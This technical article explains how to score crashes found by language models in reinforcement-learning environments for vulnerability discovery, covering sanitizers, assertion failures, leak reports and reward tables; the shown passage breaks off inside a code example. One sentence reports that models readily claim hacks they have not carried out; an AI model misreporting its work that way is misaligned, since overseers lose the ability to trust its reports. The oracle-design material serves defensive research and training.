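# Assertion Failures, Memory-Leak Reports and Sanitizer Noise as Rewards for Bug-Finding Models

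## How a crash becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the outcome, and training makes behaviour that scores highly more likely. AI developers use this method to teach models to find software vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can use to make a program do harm. The method suits the task fairly well because a machine can check part of the result. The model submits an input, the environment runs the program on it, and a crash means there is a fault somewhere.

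A simple crash detector counts many different events as crashes. Programmers write checks that deliberately stop a program when something unexpected happens. Testing tools report memory that a program never freed and arithmetic that the language standard leaves undefined, and under some conditions they report errors that never happened. The small program that runs the test can also be wrong. Many of these crashes are of no use to an attacker, so whoever sets up the training has to decide which ones earn reward, which requires some knowledge of what causes each one.

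### One rollout, step by step

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a training task. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) describes the process from the perspective of a supplier, since Brumley's firm, Bugcrowd, provides training environments to AI companies. A vulnerable program sits in a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system, so that it behaves the same way on every run. The model calls a setup function to receive the problem, uses tools to read and write files inside the container, and submits a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which is an input that makes the program misbehave observably. Brumley wants an input rather than a written answer because, in his experience, models readily claim hacks they have not carried out. A model that only names a suspicious function might also be guessing.

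*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, but its tasks are structured like those in a training set. Its 1,507 tasks are built from real vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous testing service for open-source software, found and developers later fixed. In the main version the model receives the source code, a short description of the fault and a runnable copy of the program. It can submit an input, get back the exit code and the printed output, and try again. The median project has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median reference input is 259 bytes long.

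The program under test is usually a library, which does not run by itself, so the environment runs it through a fuzzing harness, a small program that passes arbitrary input bytes to the library. Fuzzing is the older practice of running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs until one crashes it. In libFuzzer, the fuzzing engine of the compiler project LLVM, the harness is a single function. According to LLVM, this function takes a pointer to some bytes and their count, calls the library and returns zero, and libFuzzer supplies the rest of the program. The harness can stay the same when a model in training replaces the input generator.

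Suppose that the target is an image parser, an invented C library that reads picture files. A successful rollout might go like this:

1. The model reads the source and finds that the parser reserves a buffer for each row of pixels according to the width in the file's header, then copies in as many bytes as the file supplies.
2. It writes a script that produces a file with a declared width of 20 pixels, one byte each, and 24 bytes of row data.
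3. The environment hands those bytes to the harness, which calls the parser.
4. The parser writes a 21st byte into a 20-byte buffer. Checking code in the program stops the process, prints a report and sets a non-zero exit status.
5. The crash oracle, the automatic check that decides whether a submitted input counts as a success, examines the exit status and the report and returns a reward of 1. Had the parser turned the file away and exited normally, the reward would have been 0.

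Everything that follows concerns the last step. The easiest oracle to write is a naive crash oracle, which accepts any abnormal exit or any error report. (Timeouts, out-of-memory kills and altered build flags can earn the same reward by other routes.)

### Memory errors and the tools that report them

In C and C++ programs, the crashes that interest an attacker come largely from memory-safety errors. These languages don't check that a program reads and writes only inside the blocks of memory it has reserved. A write past the end of a block, called a buffer overflow, changes the adjacent data. If that data is a pointer or a length field, an attacker who chose the bytes written may gain control of the program. A read past the end can expose secrets. A use-after-free, in which the program accesses a block it has already released, can do similar damage because the block may now hold other data.

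Hardware catches the crudest of these errors. Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automatic bug-finding systems, describes hardware as the first oracle in fuzzing. An access to an invalid address violates the page tables, and the operating system stops the process with a segmentation fault. But page tables typically work in units of 4,096 bytes, so the 21st byte in the example is almost certainly on the same page as the buffer, and an ordinary build of the parser would probably keep running. Sanitizers are designed to catch errors like this. A sanitizer is checking code that the compiler adds to a program to report a class of error at run time.

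**AddressSanitizer** looks for invalid memory accesses, including overflows of heap, stack and global memory and uses of freed blocks. (The heap is the region from which a program reserves blocks while it runs.) Felicijan (2026), in *Using Address Sanitizer with clang*, gives the principle in a line: the instrumented program checks its memory accesses against a shadow memory. The shadow is a map with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's own memory. A shadow byte of 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes. A value from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many, counted from the start of the group, and a negative value means that it may use none. The shadow byte for an address *a* sits at

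shadow(*a*) = ⌊*a* / 8⌋ + a fixed offset.

Before each read or write at address *a*, the added code loads the shadow byte *s*. If *s* is 0, the access goes ahead. Otherwise, for an aligned access of *n* bytes, the code reports an error when (*a* mod 8) + *n* − 1 ≥ *s*. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation lists as a limitation that the tool maps 16 or more terabytes of address space on 64-bit machines. A 64-bit Linux process commonly has 128 terabytes of address space, and the shadow memory takes an eighth of that, or 16 terabytes.

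If blocks lay side by side, the shadow map would miss most overflows, because the stray write would land in memory the program is allowed to use. The sanitizer's allocator therefore leaves a guard zone, which LLVM calls a redzone, around each block and marks it as forbidden in the shadow map. The compiler does the same around stack and global variables. When the program frees a block, the allocator marks the whole block as forbidden and delays reusing it, so that a later access through an old pointer fails the check.

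In the image parser, the 20-byte row buffer has shadow bytes 0, 0 and 4, followed by negative values for the guard zone. Counting from zero, the first stray write goes to byte 20, which is position 4 in the third group. The shadow byte *s* for that group is 4, and 4 + 1 − 1 ≥ 4, so the check fails and the program stops. The report gives the type of error, the size of the access, the address's location relative to the nearest block, and the functions running at the time.

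According to LLVM, AddressSanitizer exits at the first error by design, because corrupted memory leaves the program in an inconsistent state and later reports could be misleading. LLVM also states that the tool "does not produce false alarms", meaning that the accesses it reports really are invalid, though an attacker may not be able to trigger them in the finished product. The tool does miss some errors, including writes that skip over the guard zone into another live block and overflows from one field of a structure into the next. In both cases the oracle receives no report and gives no reward.

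**LeakSanitizer** looks for memory that the program allocated, never freed and can no longer reach. It runs when the process exits, by which point the code under test may have handled its input correctly. According to LLVM's *LeakSanitizer* page, AddressSanitizer includes it and enables it by default on supported platforms, including Linux. A team that uses AddressSanitizer only to detect memory corruption therefore gets leak reports as well.

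**MemorySanitizer** looks for uses of memory that the program has not yet written to, such as a branch that depends on an uninitialised value. LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* page warns that all of the program's code needs the instrumentation, libraries included, and that false reports may otherwise follow. Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, cannot combine it with AddressSanitizer, so it needs a build of its own. (Team Atlanta's write-up glosses it as a detector of memory leaks. The names invite the slip, which would do real harm in a reward rule.)

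**UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer** checks for operations that the language standard leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow, shifts by too many bits and the use of null or misaligned pointers. LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* page also lists optional checks for operations that are well defined but often unintentional, such as unsigned overflow.

### Six crashing inputs

The image parser provides one case of each kind. All six inputs produce something that an oracle might accept as a crash, although some do not crash the program in the everyday sense.

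- **Input A** is the file with too much row data. The parser writes past the end of a heap buffer.
- **Input B** makes a debug assertion fail. An assertion failure is a stop triggered by the program's own check that a condition its author expected to hold does not hold, and the released version of the parser leaves this check out.
- **Input C** has a damaged header. The parser correctly refuses the file, but on that error path it forgets to free a buffer.
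- **Input D** contains compressed pixels. A decompression library, compiled without MemorySanitizer, fills a buffer properly; MemorySanitizer has no record of the writes and reports the first use of the buffer as a use of uninitialised memory.
- **Input E** declares a huge width and height, and their product overflows a signed integer in the calculation of the buffer's size.
- **Input F** exposes a bug in the harness, which asks the parser for pixels before it has read the header. The parser aborts. No real application calls it in that order.

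### What the process leaves behind

After the process ends, the oracle has its exit status and some printed text. By convention, a status of 0 means success. If a signal (the operating system's way of interrupting a process) killed the program, a shell usually shows 128 plus the signal's number. A failed assertion or a deliberate abort raises SIGABRT, which is signal 6 and so appears as 134.

The harness complicates this, because libFuzzer catches signals itself. It intercepts SIGABRT by default, according to a copy of its flag list hosted by Raptor Computing Systems. In LLVM's source code, libFuzzer responds to a caught signal by printing a "deadly signal" header, saving the input and exiting with a single error code. Karan (2020) reported that code as 77 in *LibFuzzer exits with code 77*. The sanitizers have handlers too, but going by the defaults in Code Browser's *sanitizer flags.inc*,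 they handle segmentation faults and bus errors but not SIGABRT. Woboq's *asan_flags.cpp* gives a default exit code of 1 for AddressSanitizer's own reports.

The table gives the behaviour on Linux with default settings unless it states otherwise.

| Event | Signal | Exit status | Report header | Does the program continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid access under AddressSanitizer | none | 1 | `ERROR: AddressSanitizer`, then the report type | no |
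| Memory leak | none | non-zero | `ERROR: LeakSanitizer: detected memory leaks` | it has already finished |
| Uninitialised value under MemorySanitizer | none | 1 | `WARNING: MemorySanitizer: use-of-uninitialized-value` | no |
| Undefined behaviour, most checks | none | the program's own, often 0 | file and line, then `runtime error:` | yes |
| Undefined behaviour, checks made fatal | none | 1 | the same | no |
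| Undefined behaviour, trap mode | SIGILL or SIGTRAP | death by signal | none from the sanitizer | no |
| Failed assertion or abort, in libFuzzer | SIGABRT, caught | 77 | `ERROR: libFuzzer: deadly signal` | no |
| Failed assertion or abort, no handler | SIGABRT | 134 in a shell | the program's own message, if any | no |
| Code under test calls `exit`, in libFuzzer | none | non-zero | `ERROR: libFuzzer: fuzz target exited` | no |

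The "deadly signal" header is also the expected result in LLVM's *deep-recursion.test* for a stack overflow, where a function calls itself until memory for calls runs out. The last row comes from Fuchsia's *exit-report.test*, where a target that merely exits produces an error report and a saved input. The first column would be different on macOS and Android because sanitizers there finish with SIGABRT, as a user of LLVM's forum noted in *Why do sanitizers abort on error by default on mac and android*.

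Exit codes are poor labels for sanitizer reports. One fuzzer's developers gave each sanitizer its own code to tell the reports apart. Pigweed's *[SAN] Fix broken exitcode policy* records that they went back to a single code because the setting is global, so the last value applied to every sanitizer. MemorySanitizer used to exit with 77 until LLVM's *[msan] Do not use 77 as exit code, instead use 1* (2020) changed it. The test runner Meson treats 77 as "skipped", so it had been listing tests with real MemorySanitizer findings as skipped.

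We apply three simple oracles to the six inputs. We assume a libFuzzer harness, with input D run on a MemorySanitizer build, input E on an UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer build and the rest on an AddressSanitizer build.

| Input | Non-zero exit status | Output contains "ERROR" | Output contains "error" in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, heap overflow write | reward | reward | reward |
| B, debug assertion | reward | reward | reward |
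| C, leak on an error path | reward | reward | reward |
| D, false MemorySanitizer report | reward | no reward | no reward |
| E, signed overflow | no reward | no reward | reward |
| F, harness bug | reward | reward | reward |

No column separates A from B, C and F. The two searches reject input D only because MemorySanitizer's header begins with "WARNING", so they would also reject a true report from that tool. Whether input E earns reward depends on capitalization or configuration. MaskRay notes in *All about UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* that nearly all of that tool's checks let the program continue by default, but according to Chromium's *libFuzzer Integration Reference*, setting `halt_on_error=1` in an environment variable makes the program stop. With that option set, the same input and bug earn reward in every column except the middle one. Searching for the word "AddressSanitizer" would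 still let in the leak, because the summary line of a leak report reads "SUMMARY: AddressSanitizer" when the leak detector runs together with AddressSanitizer.

### Security-relevant crashes

A crash is security-relevant if its cause lets an attacker who controls the input do harm in the deployed program. The definition depends on the cause of the crash rather than the report, so it excludes input D, where nothing went wrong in memory. It also excludes input F, whose cause is in the harness, which is not deployed. Input A clearly qualifies if the parser runs in, say, a web service that accepts pictures from strangers. Inputs B, C and E are harder to judge because each depends on facts that the report does not contain: what the released parser does without the assertion, how often a running service can leak memory before it matters, and where the program uses the overflowed number.

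An oracle could withhold the reward until the model produces a working attack. Brumley stresses that a crash demonstrates only a fault. He reports a test on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, all of which a human expert had confirmed as exploitable. Anthropic's Mythos triggered 39 of them and ran code of its own choosing on 30, while Google's Gemini triggered roughly half and ran its own code on none. An oracle that rewarded only code execution would have given Gemini nothing for the vulnerabilities it had triggered. For a task meant to teach discovery, relevance has to depend on the fault and not on how far the model got with it.

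Under this definition, an oracle can err in two ways. It can reward a crash that is not security-relevant (a false accept), as all three simple oracles do with input F, or fail to reward one that is (a false reject). For example, another file might make the parser return a picture containing uninitialised memory, with scraps of an earlier user's image in it. MemorySanitizer would print a warning, but an oracle searching for "ERROR" would give no reward. Ignoring MemorySanitizer altogether would fix the problem with input D, but it would also discard a common type of real vulnerability. Of the real, since-repaired vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues collected, 19.0% have "use of uninitialised value" as their report type, second only to heap overflow reads at 30.4%.

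## Assertion failures and deliberate aborts

Inputs B and F both cause an abort, and under libFuzzer the oracle gets the same exit status and "deadly signal" header for both. But B trips a debug assertion in the parser, while F aborts because of a mistake in the harness. To score them correctly, the oracle needs information missing from the header about which code stopped the program, whether the deployed program contains that code, and what the program would have done without it.

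### What `assert()` compiles to

In C, `assert` is a macro, a piece of shorthand that the compiler expands before it translates the program. Suppose that the image parser reads a palette, which is a list of colours, and expects at most 256 entries. In an ordinary Linux build, `assert(n <= 256)` expands to roughly this:

```c
if (!(n <= 256))
    __assert_fail("n <= 256", "palette.c", 41, "read_palette");
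```

When an assertion fails, `__assert_fail` prints the condition with its file, line and function, then calls `abort()`, which raises SIGABRT. If the build defines `NDEBUG`, `assert` expands to `((void)0)` and the program never runs the code in the condition. For example, `assert(read_header(f) == 0)` reads no header in such a build. Chromium's *CHECK(), DCHECK() and NOTREACHED()* contains the same warning about DCHECK, the project's debug assertion.

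Projects differ in when they define `NDEBUG`. The build tool CMake defines it in its standard Release configuration. Older `configure` scripts mostly leave the choice to the project, so some shipped C programs still contain active assertions. SQLite, an embeddable database, defines `NDEBUG` itself unless the builder asks for a debug version. Whoever writes the reward rule has to check the shipped build's flags, because an assertion looks the same in the source whether or not it is active.

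When the assertion in input B fails, libFuzzer prints a stack trace that starts with frames from its own signal handler, followed by `raise`, `abort` and `__assert_fail`. An oracle has to skip all of these to reach the top project frame, the first function that belongs to the project, which here is `read_palette`. The only plain label in the output is the line that ends "Assertion `n <= 256' failed". The C library prints that line, so an oracle that keeps only the sanitizer's report will lose it. Some checks print nothing. Chromium discards the log messages of its release checks in production builds, and on Linux those checks typically end in a trap signal instead of SIGABRT.

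### Where aborts come from

Five sources can produce the same bare abort: debug-only assertions, checks that stay in release builds, hardening code, language-level stops and the harness. The table splits hardening and language-level stops further because the cases within each differ in the state of memory when the program stops.

| What stops the program | Typical output on Linux | In the released program? | Memory at that moment |
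|---|---|---|---|
| Debug-only assertion | `Assertion ... failed` | no | usually intact |
| Check kept in release builds | the project's own message, or none | yes | usually intact |
| Stack protector | `*** stack smashing detected ***` | usually | already corrupted |
| Heap-consistency check | `corrupted size vs. prev_size` and similar | yes, with the GNU C library | already corrupted |
| Bounds check in a hardened library | the library's message, or none | depends on the build | usually intact |
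| Rust panic | `panicked at`, with file and line | mostly | usually intact |
| Uncaught Java exception | the exception's class and a stack trace | yes, unless the application catches it | usually intact |
| Harness error | any of the above | no | varies |

Chromium's CHECK assertion runs in every build, while DCHECK runs only in developer builds, in tests and in a tiny number of users' copies. In an example from Chromium's guidance, the code searches a container for a key, uses CHECK to confirm that the search found something, and writes to the result. According to a comment in the example, the next line would cause a security bug if the condition were false. A CHECK like this therefore fails where there would otherwise be a vulnerability, and it stops the program before the unsafe line runs.

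The stack protector places a random value between a function's local buffers and its return address, and compares it just before the function returns. The GNU C library's allocator compares the size fields that it keeps beside each block of heap memory. Both checks run after the stray write, so either abort is good evidence of memory corruption. It is also late evidence, and the function that aborts may have nothing to do with the one that did the damage. Rerunning the input under AddressSanitizer usually finds the original access. (AddressSanitizer replaces the allocator, so the C library's heap messages appear mainly when the oracle runs an ordinary build.)

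Bounds checks in a hardened library run before the access. Chromium builds against a version of libc++, LLVM's C++ standard library, that aborts when code indexes a container out of range. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* calls this "a safe crash" and treats it as a functional bug if the input reliably crashes production builds. A product that builds the same source code with an unhardened library could perform the out-of-range access, and Chromium leaves it to the makers of such products to know how they compile their code. An oracle that rewarded every abort from hardening code would reward these safe crashes, but it would miss the overflow behind a stack-smashing message if it ignored all such aborts.

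Rust stops a program with a panic when, for instance, an array index is out of range, in both debug and release builds. By default, integer overflow causes a panic in a debug build, but in a release build the number wraps around. The usual Rust fuzzing tool, cargo-fuzz, turns the debug checks on, so an overflow panic needs the same investigation as input B. A Java library may throw an exception to reject a bad file, and a careful harness catches the exceptions that the library documents. An uncaught exception often marks a bug, but Java checks array bounds itself, so the attacker typically gets a failed request or at worst a stopped process. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, also throws its own exceptions when input reaches something dangerous, such as a system command. The oracle can identify these by their class name and should treat them as serious.

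The function that stops the program may not contain the bug. With input F, a check inside the parser stops the program, so the top project frame is in the parser, but the bug is in the harness, which requested pixels too early. In other cases, the harness calls `abort()` because of a bug in the library. For example, some harnesses compress data, decompress it and abort if the result differs from the original.

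### Rebuilding without assertions

For input B, the useful experiment is to take the assertion away and see what the program does next:

1. Check that the deployed build really omits the assertion. If it doesn't, the question becomes whether the stop itself does harm.
2. Rebuild the parser with `NDEBUG` defined, or with whatever switch the project uses for its own macros. Keep AddressSanitizer and the harness as they were.
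3. Run the same input again.
4. Read the code from the violated condition to the places where the program uses the value.

Two versions of the palette code show why the experiment is worth the trouble. They differ in one line.

```c
uint8_t palette[256];
int n = read_u16(f);             /* number of colours, from the file */
assert(n <= 256);
if (n > 256) return BAD_FILE;    /* only in the careful version */
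for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    palette[i] = read_u8(f);
```

Suppose input B declares 300 colours and supplies them all. With assertions on, both versions abort at the third line with the same message. With assertions off, the careful version rejects the file and the harness returns normally. The other version writes 300 bytes into a 256-byte array, so the last 44 bytes, which the file's creator controls, land past the end. AddressSanitizer stops it at `palette[256]` and reports a stack-buffer-overflow.

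A common third outcome is a null dereference. If the assertion was guarding against a null pointer, the rebuilt program will probably crash when it uses that pointer. Chromium does not count a null dereference as a security bug when the offset from zero is small, fixed and consistent, because the operating systems that Chrome supports never let a program map memory there. It does count one if an attacker might control the offset or if the offset exceeds 32 kilobytes.

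A memory error in the rebuilt program is strong evidence if the harness is sound, but a clean exit is weaker evidence. If `palette` were a field in a larger structure, the extra 44 bytes could land in the next field, and AddressSanitizer would not detect the overflow. The input might also violate the condition by too little to cause an error, since 300 colours could be harmless where 60,000 would overflow a later buffer. The fourth step therefore involves reading the code after the assertion. Nobody can do that for every rollout, but many rollouts will hit the same few assertions, and an engineer can read the code after each of those once while building the task. The automatic rerun should still happen every time, because a later input may do damage after violating an assertion that earlier inputs violated harmlessly.

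Maik (2022) reported on the SQLite user forum that a sequence of SQL statements made a test program abort on an assertion in the function `sqlite3FindInIndex`. Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, replied that the failure did not indicate a memory error or any other opening for an exploit, and that omitting the assertion would avoid the crash. The failure did reveal that SQLite might return a wrong answer in obscure circumstances. A model that found such an input would therefore have found a real bug, but one with no evident use to an attacker.

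The other case came from Big Sleep, a bug-finding agent that Google built on a language model. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's vulnerability research team, described the bug as an exploitable stack buffer underflow, meaning an access before the start of an array on the stack. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report. The faulty function, `seriesBestIndex`, computes an array index by subtracting 1 from a column number. For a condition on the row identifier, the column number is −1, so the index becomes −2. An assertion shortly before the write to the array requires the index to be between 0 and 2. A debug build therefore stops with an assertion failure, and an oracle that discarded all assertion failures would have discarded this exploitable bug.

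A release build has no such assertion and continues to the write. The original bug report, which Vulners reproduces, includes an AddressSanitizer trace of what happens next. The array begins at offset 32 in the function's stack frame, and the access falls at offset 24, two four-byte integers too early. Project Zero judged the bug likely to be exploitable because, depending on the compiler and build settings, the write may let an attacker overwrite a pointer. The practical impact was limited because SQLite's command-line shell enables the extension containing this function by default, but the library does not. A reward rule tied to the deployed program would have to specify whether it means the shell or the library.

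### Checking the harness first

The same experiment can be misleading for input F. If we remove the assertion that makes the parser abort, the parser goes on to use row data that was never set up, and AddressSanitizer may well report an invalid access. That would look like a vulnerability by the standard used for input B, but an attacker can't reach the error because only the harness makes the call that triggers it.

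The harness check therefore has to come before the rebuild. For input F, an engineer compares the harness with the library's documentation, moves the call that reads the header to where it belongs, and runs the input again. If the crash goes away, the harness caused it. If the project ships a command-line tool, running the file through it is quicker, but a tool that uses only part of the library may miss a real fault. Chromium requires inputs in outside reports to show the problem in `chrome` or in `d8`, the standalone shell for its JavaScript engine, because memory corruption in a test program doesn't harm Chromium's users.

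The AI Cyber Challenge adopted a similar condition. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as something that enables a crash reachable through the harness. Unlike the semifinal rules, it accepts crashes that no sanitizer caused, including assertion failures and other aborts. It also requires each submission to show a problem in the program's source code and not just in the harness. A reproducible submission that fails this requirement scores nothing but doesn't lower the team's accuracy score.

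### When the stop is the harm

The rebuild test is the wrong test if the released program keeps the check. The standard example is BIND, a widely used domain name system server. *CVE-2015-5477* (2015), an advisory from BIND's maintainer, ISC, describes how a single crafted packet could make a `REQUIRE` assertion fail and the server exit. ISC rated the flaw critical and remotely exploitable. It affected releases going back to 9.1.0, whether the server was looking up names for clients or answering for the domains it hosts.

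Administrators could not prevent the problem by changing the server's configuration. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2015-5477 bind* (2015), access lists gave no protection because the faulty code ran before the server checked them. Four days after the disclosure, McNally told ISC's mailing list in *CVE-2015-5477* (2015) that an unconnected party had published code said to trigger the flaw.

The bug was small. The server searched one part of the packet for a TKEY record, which two machines use to agree on a key, and then searched another part using a pointer left over from the first search. An assertion at the start of the second search required that pointer to be empty. If someone had removed the assertion and rerun the packet, the search would probably have overwritten the old pointer and continued without any memory error. Anyone relying on the rebuild test would then have classified a critical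 vulnerability as a harmless assertion failure.

In this case, a stranger can shut down a service that other people depend on with one packet and no password, without corrupting memory. The same kind of abort in the image parser only makes one conversion fail when the parser runs in a command-line tool. But when a server handles many customers' pictures in one process, they all lose the service until the process restarts, and the attacker can send the picture again. The crash output would be the same in both settings, so the task's author has to specify which one applies.

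### Chromium's policy on CHECK and DCHECK

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, generally takes the opposite position to ISC. It does not class denial of service as a security problem, and its FAQ gives "a way to hit a `CHECK`" as an example of a crash to report as an ordinary bug. Such bugs earn nothing under its vulnerability reward programme. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* states that "most crashes do not indicate vulnerabilities", since the browser deliberately stops itself when it runs out of memory or meets another exceptional condition. The difference from BIND makes sense because a malicious web page that crashes its own tab does little harm beyond that tab, whereas the packet that stopped BIND cut off everyone who used the server.

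A failed DCHECK needs more thought, because the version of Chrome that users run continues past it. Chromium tells developers to treat a violated condition as undefined behaviour and warns that continuing past one often creates a vulnerability. Elsewhere it advises them to use CHECK unless the condition is expensive to compute, on the grounds that a crash is better than an exploit. It also classes a bug as a security issue only if the bug affects a version and configuration that Chromium ships. Together, these rules give roughly the test described above for input B, under which a DCHECK failure matters when the shipped program goes on to misbehave in a way an attacker can use.

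The JavaScript engine V8 is an exception. The severity guidelines list "DCHECK correctness failures in v8" as high severity, next to memory corruption. Chromium's *Security Shepherd*, a guide for the staff who sort incoming reports, warns that failed CHECKs in V8 can also have security implications and tells the sorter to pass them to a V8 specialist with a provisional rating of high. This is probably because V8 compiles scripts into machine code based on assumptions about the data. If an assumption is false, a slightly different script may get past the check and run the faulty code. A reward rule that discarded assertion failures in V8 tasks would contradict the security team's guidance.

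An assertion can also change from DCHECK-like to CHECK-like over time. Dawn, the graphics component behind Chrome's WebGPU feature, received an influx of security bugs that people had found with AI tools. In response, *Checking asserts* (petermcneeley, 2026) set out a plan to turn some of Dawn's debug-only assertions into release checks, because they would have caught real vulnerabilities had they been active. The plan covers checks that take one or two instructions, such as tests of memory bounds, but not null checks where the next line would crash harmlessly anyway. A second change makes supposedly unreachable code crash in release builds too, after a case in which an invalid value in a jump table could have given an attacker full control of execution. Once such a change ships, an assertion failure that used to conceal a vulnerability becomes a safe crash, and a reward rule written for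 the older version is out of date.

Fixes that add a deliberate abort can cause the differential test to reject valid inputs, because the test accepts an input only if it crashes the vulnerable build and does not crash the repaired one. Chromium's *You’ve just been assigned a security bug…* mentions converting an incorrect DCHECK into either an early return or a CHECK. If the developer chose a CHECK, the repaired program still aborts on the attacker's input, though it does so safely. A differential test that compares only exit codes counts this as a second crash and gives no reward, which is a false reject. The test can avoid this error by comparing the kind of crash each build produces, since a memory error before the fix and a deliberate abort after it should count as a repair.

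### What Mozilla found in model-written reports

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files. The model first found a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, which three people validated by hand. By the time they had submitted it, the model had produced fifty more unique crashing inputs. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, including crashes whose security implications were uncertain.

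Anthropic submitted 112 unique reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* lists 22 catalogued vulnerabilities, with 14 high-severity bugs, and 90 other bugs, so about a fifth of the reports led to a vulnerability. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the rest as non-security issues such as crashes and logic errors. According to Mozilla, a number of the lower-severity findings were assertion failures of a kind fuzzers traditionally find. Neither Mozilla nor Anthropic says how many of the findings were assertion failures.

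The people who had to fix the model's findings did not consider most of them vulnerabilities, though many of the non-vulnerabilities were still real bugs. Saying that a naive crash oracle would have been wrong four times out of five would somewhat overstate the problem, since some of the 90 were logic errors that may not have crashed anything, and Mozilla had invited doubtful reports.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports very different proportions for a later effort. It covers 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, of which 180 were rated high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla's low rating, given to only 4% of these bugs, is for those that are far from harming a user, such as "a safe crash". Some improvement is plausible, since the model was newer and Mozilla had built its own system for running it and filtering its output. But the two percentages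 do not measure the same thing, because Mozilla had already accepted the 271 as security bugs, whereas the 112 were everything Anthropic sent.

Mozilla's rating method is more useful to someone writing an oracle. Mozilla assigns the high rating based on predictable symptoms, such as a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access that AddressSanitizer reports, and generally doesn't build an exploit to confirm it. It assumes that any such error could be exploitable with enough effort, and prefers to spend its time finding and fixing more bugs. An oracle can easily apply the same rule. But a debug assertion will never satisfy the rule on the first run, because the program stops before AddressSanitizer has anything to report. The rule therefore works for aborts only when combined with the rebuild.

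### Which aborts to reward

Before training starts, each task's author needs to record which checks survive in the deployed program's release build, whether the program's libraries are hardened, and whether one crash interrupts service for other people. Once those facts are recorded and the harness check is done, an abort can be scored as follows.

| What the investigation finds | Reward |
|---|---|
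| Without its debug assertions, the program makes a memory error that an attacker could use | full |
| A stack-protector or heap-consistency abort leads back to a memory error in the project's code | full |
| A release check, panic or exception lets an outsider stop a service that others rely on | full |
| A bounds check stops an out-of-range access, and nobody else loses service | partial, or full if the deployed build lacks the check |
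| The program survives without the assertion, but the code that follows might still corrupt memory on another input | partial |
| The program handles the violated condition properly or, at worst, gives a wrong answer with no security consequence | none |
| A release check stops only the attacker's own session or a single-user tool | none |
| The program stops deliberately because memory has run out, and nobody else loses service | none |
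| The crash disappears when an engineer corrects the harness | none |

A model should get partial reward for finding a real fault in the project when it hasn't shown that the fault is harmful. This reward has to be small enough that collecting such faults never earns more than finding a memory error. Where the maintainers treat assertion failures as security bugs, as Chromium does for V8, an assertion failure should earn full reward unless a specialist has ruled it harmless.

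## Memory-leak reports

Input C produces an error report, but the program's only fault is that it never frees a buffer. Whether this leak matters depends on how long the program keeps running afterwards and how often an attacker can resend the file, and neither can be learned from a single harness run.

### How LeakSanitizer finds a leak

LeakSanitizer adds no checks to the compiled code. MaskRay's *All about LeakSanitizer* explains that it works entirely at run time, by intercepting the functions that allocate and free heap memory. For each block it records the size and the stack trace at the moment of allocation. The scan at exit resembles the marking phase of a garbage collector:

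1. It suspends every thread. On Linux it does this through `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers use.
2. It collects the roots, which are the places where the program could still hold a pointer: global variables and each thread's stack, registers and thread-local storage.
3. It reads every aligned word in the roots. If a word looks like a heap address and falls inside an allocated block, the scan marks that block as reachable and reads its contents in the same way, until it finds no new blocks.
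4. It goes through all the allocated blocks and reports the unmarked ones.

Some container configurations forbid `ptrace`. LeakSanitizer then typically stops with a fatal error and a non-zero exit status whatever the input, so a naive crash oracle would reward any file.

A leak is indirect if another leaked block points to it, and direct otherwise. If the parser loses a picture structure that holds the only pointer to a row buffer, the structure is a direct leak and the buffer is an indirect one. Code that disposes of the structure properly will usually free both. Two lost blocks that point to each other both count as indirect, so an oracle that searched only for "Direct leak" would miss them.

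The scan can't tell a pointer from a number that happens to have the same value, and it follows out-of-date pointers left on the stack. Either can hide a real leak, so whether a report appears may depend on the compiler version or optimisation level. The scan can also report false leaks, such as when a program stores addresses in an altered form that the scan doesn't recognise. In *fuzz*, MarcoFalke (2019) suppressed a false leak report about Bitcoin Core's secure allocator.

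### libFuzzer's own check and the switches

libFuzzer runs many inputs in one process, so a scan at exit would not show which input caused a leak. LLVM's *FuzzerLoop.cpp* therefore contains a second check, which runs after each input. Because a scan is expensive, libFuzzer first compares the number of allocations with the number of frees. If there were more allocations, it runs the same input again, and it requests a scan only if the second run also allocates more than it frees. The rerun filters out memory that a library sets up once, on first use. If the scan finds a leak, libFuzzer exits with its usual error code. While fuzzing it also saves the input in a file whose name begins with `leak-`, but it skips this when it replays individual files, so an oracle should not wait for one. After about 1,000 scans without a leak, libFuzzer stops checking and prints a message that the target probably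 accumulates memory in global state.

LLVM currently marks its test of this leak output as unsupported on every target, so the behaviour is worth confirming on the compiler in use.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `-detect_leaks=0` on the libFuzzer command line | turns off the check after each input, but the scan at exit still runs |
| `leak_check_at_exit=0` in `ASAN_OPTIONS` | turns off the scan at exit, but libFuzzer's check still runs |
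| `detect_leaks=0` in `ASAN_OPTIONS` | turns off both |
| `leak:name` in a suppressions file | hides leaks whose allocation trace contains a matching function, source file or module |

Two settings share a name, and input C will still end in an error if an engineer uses only the libFuzzer one. Suppressions can also hide too much. In one of MaskRay's examples, `leak:main` hides every leak in the program because `main` is at the bottom of each trace. A suppression that named the harness function would hide every leak in the library calls that function makes.

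### Input C, step by step

The relevant part of the parser might look like this:

```c
int parse_image(struct file *f) {
    uint8_t *buf = malloc(4096);
    if (buf == NULL) return NO_MEMORY;
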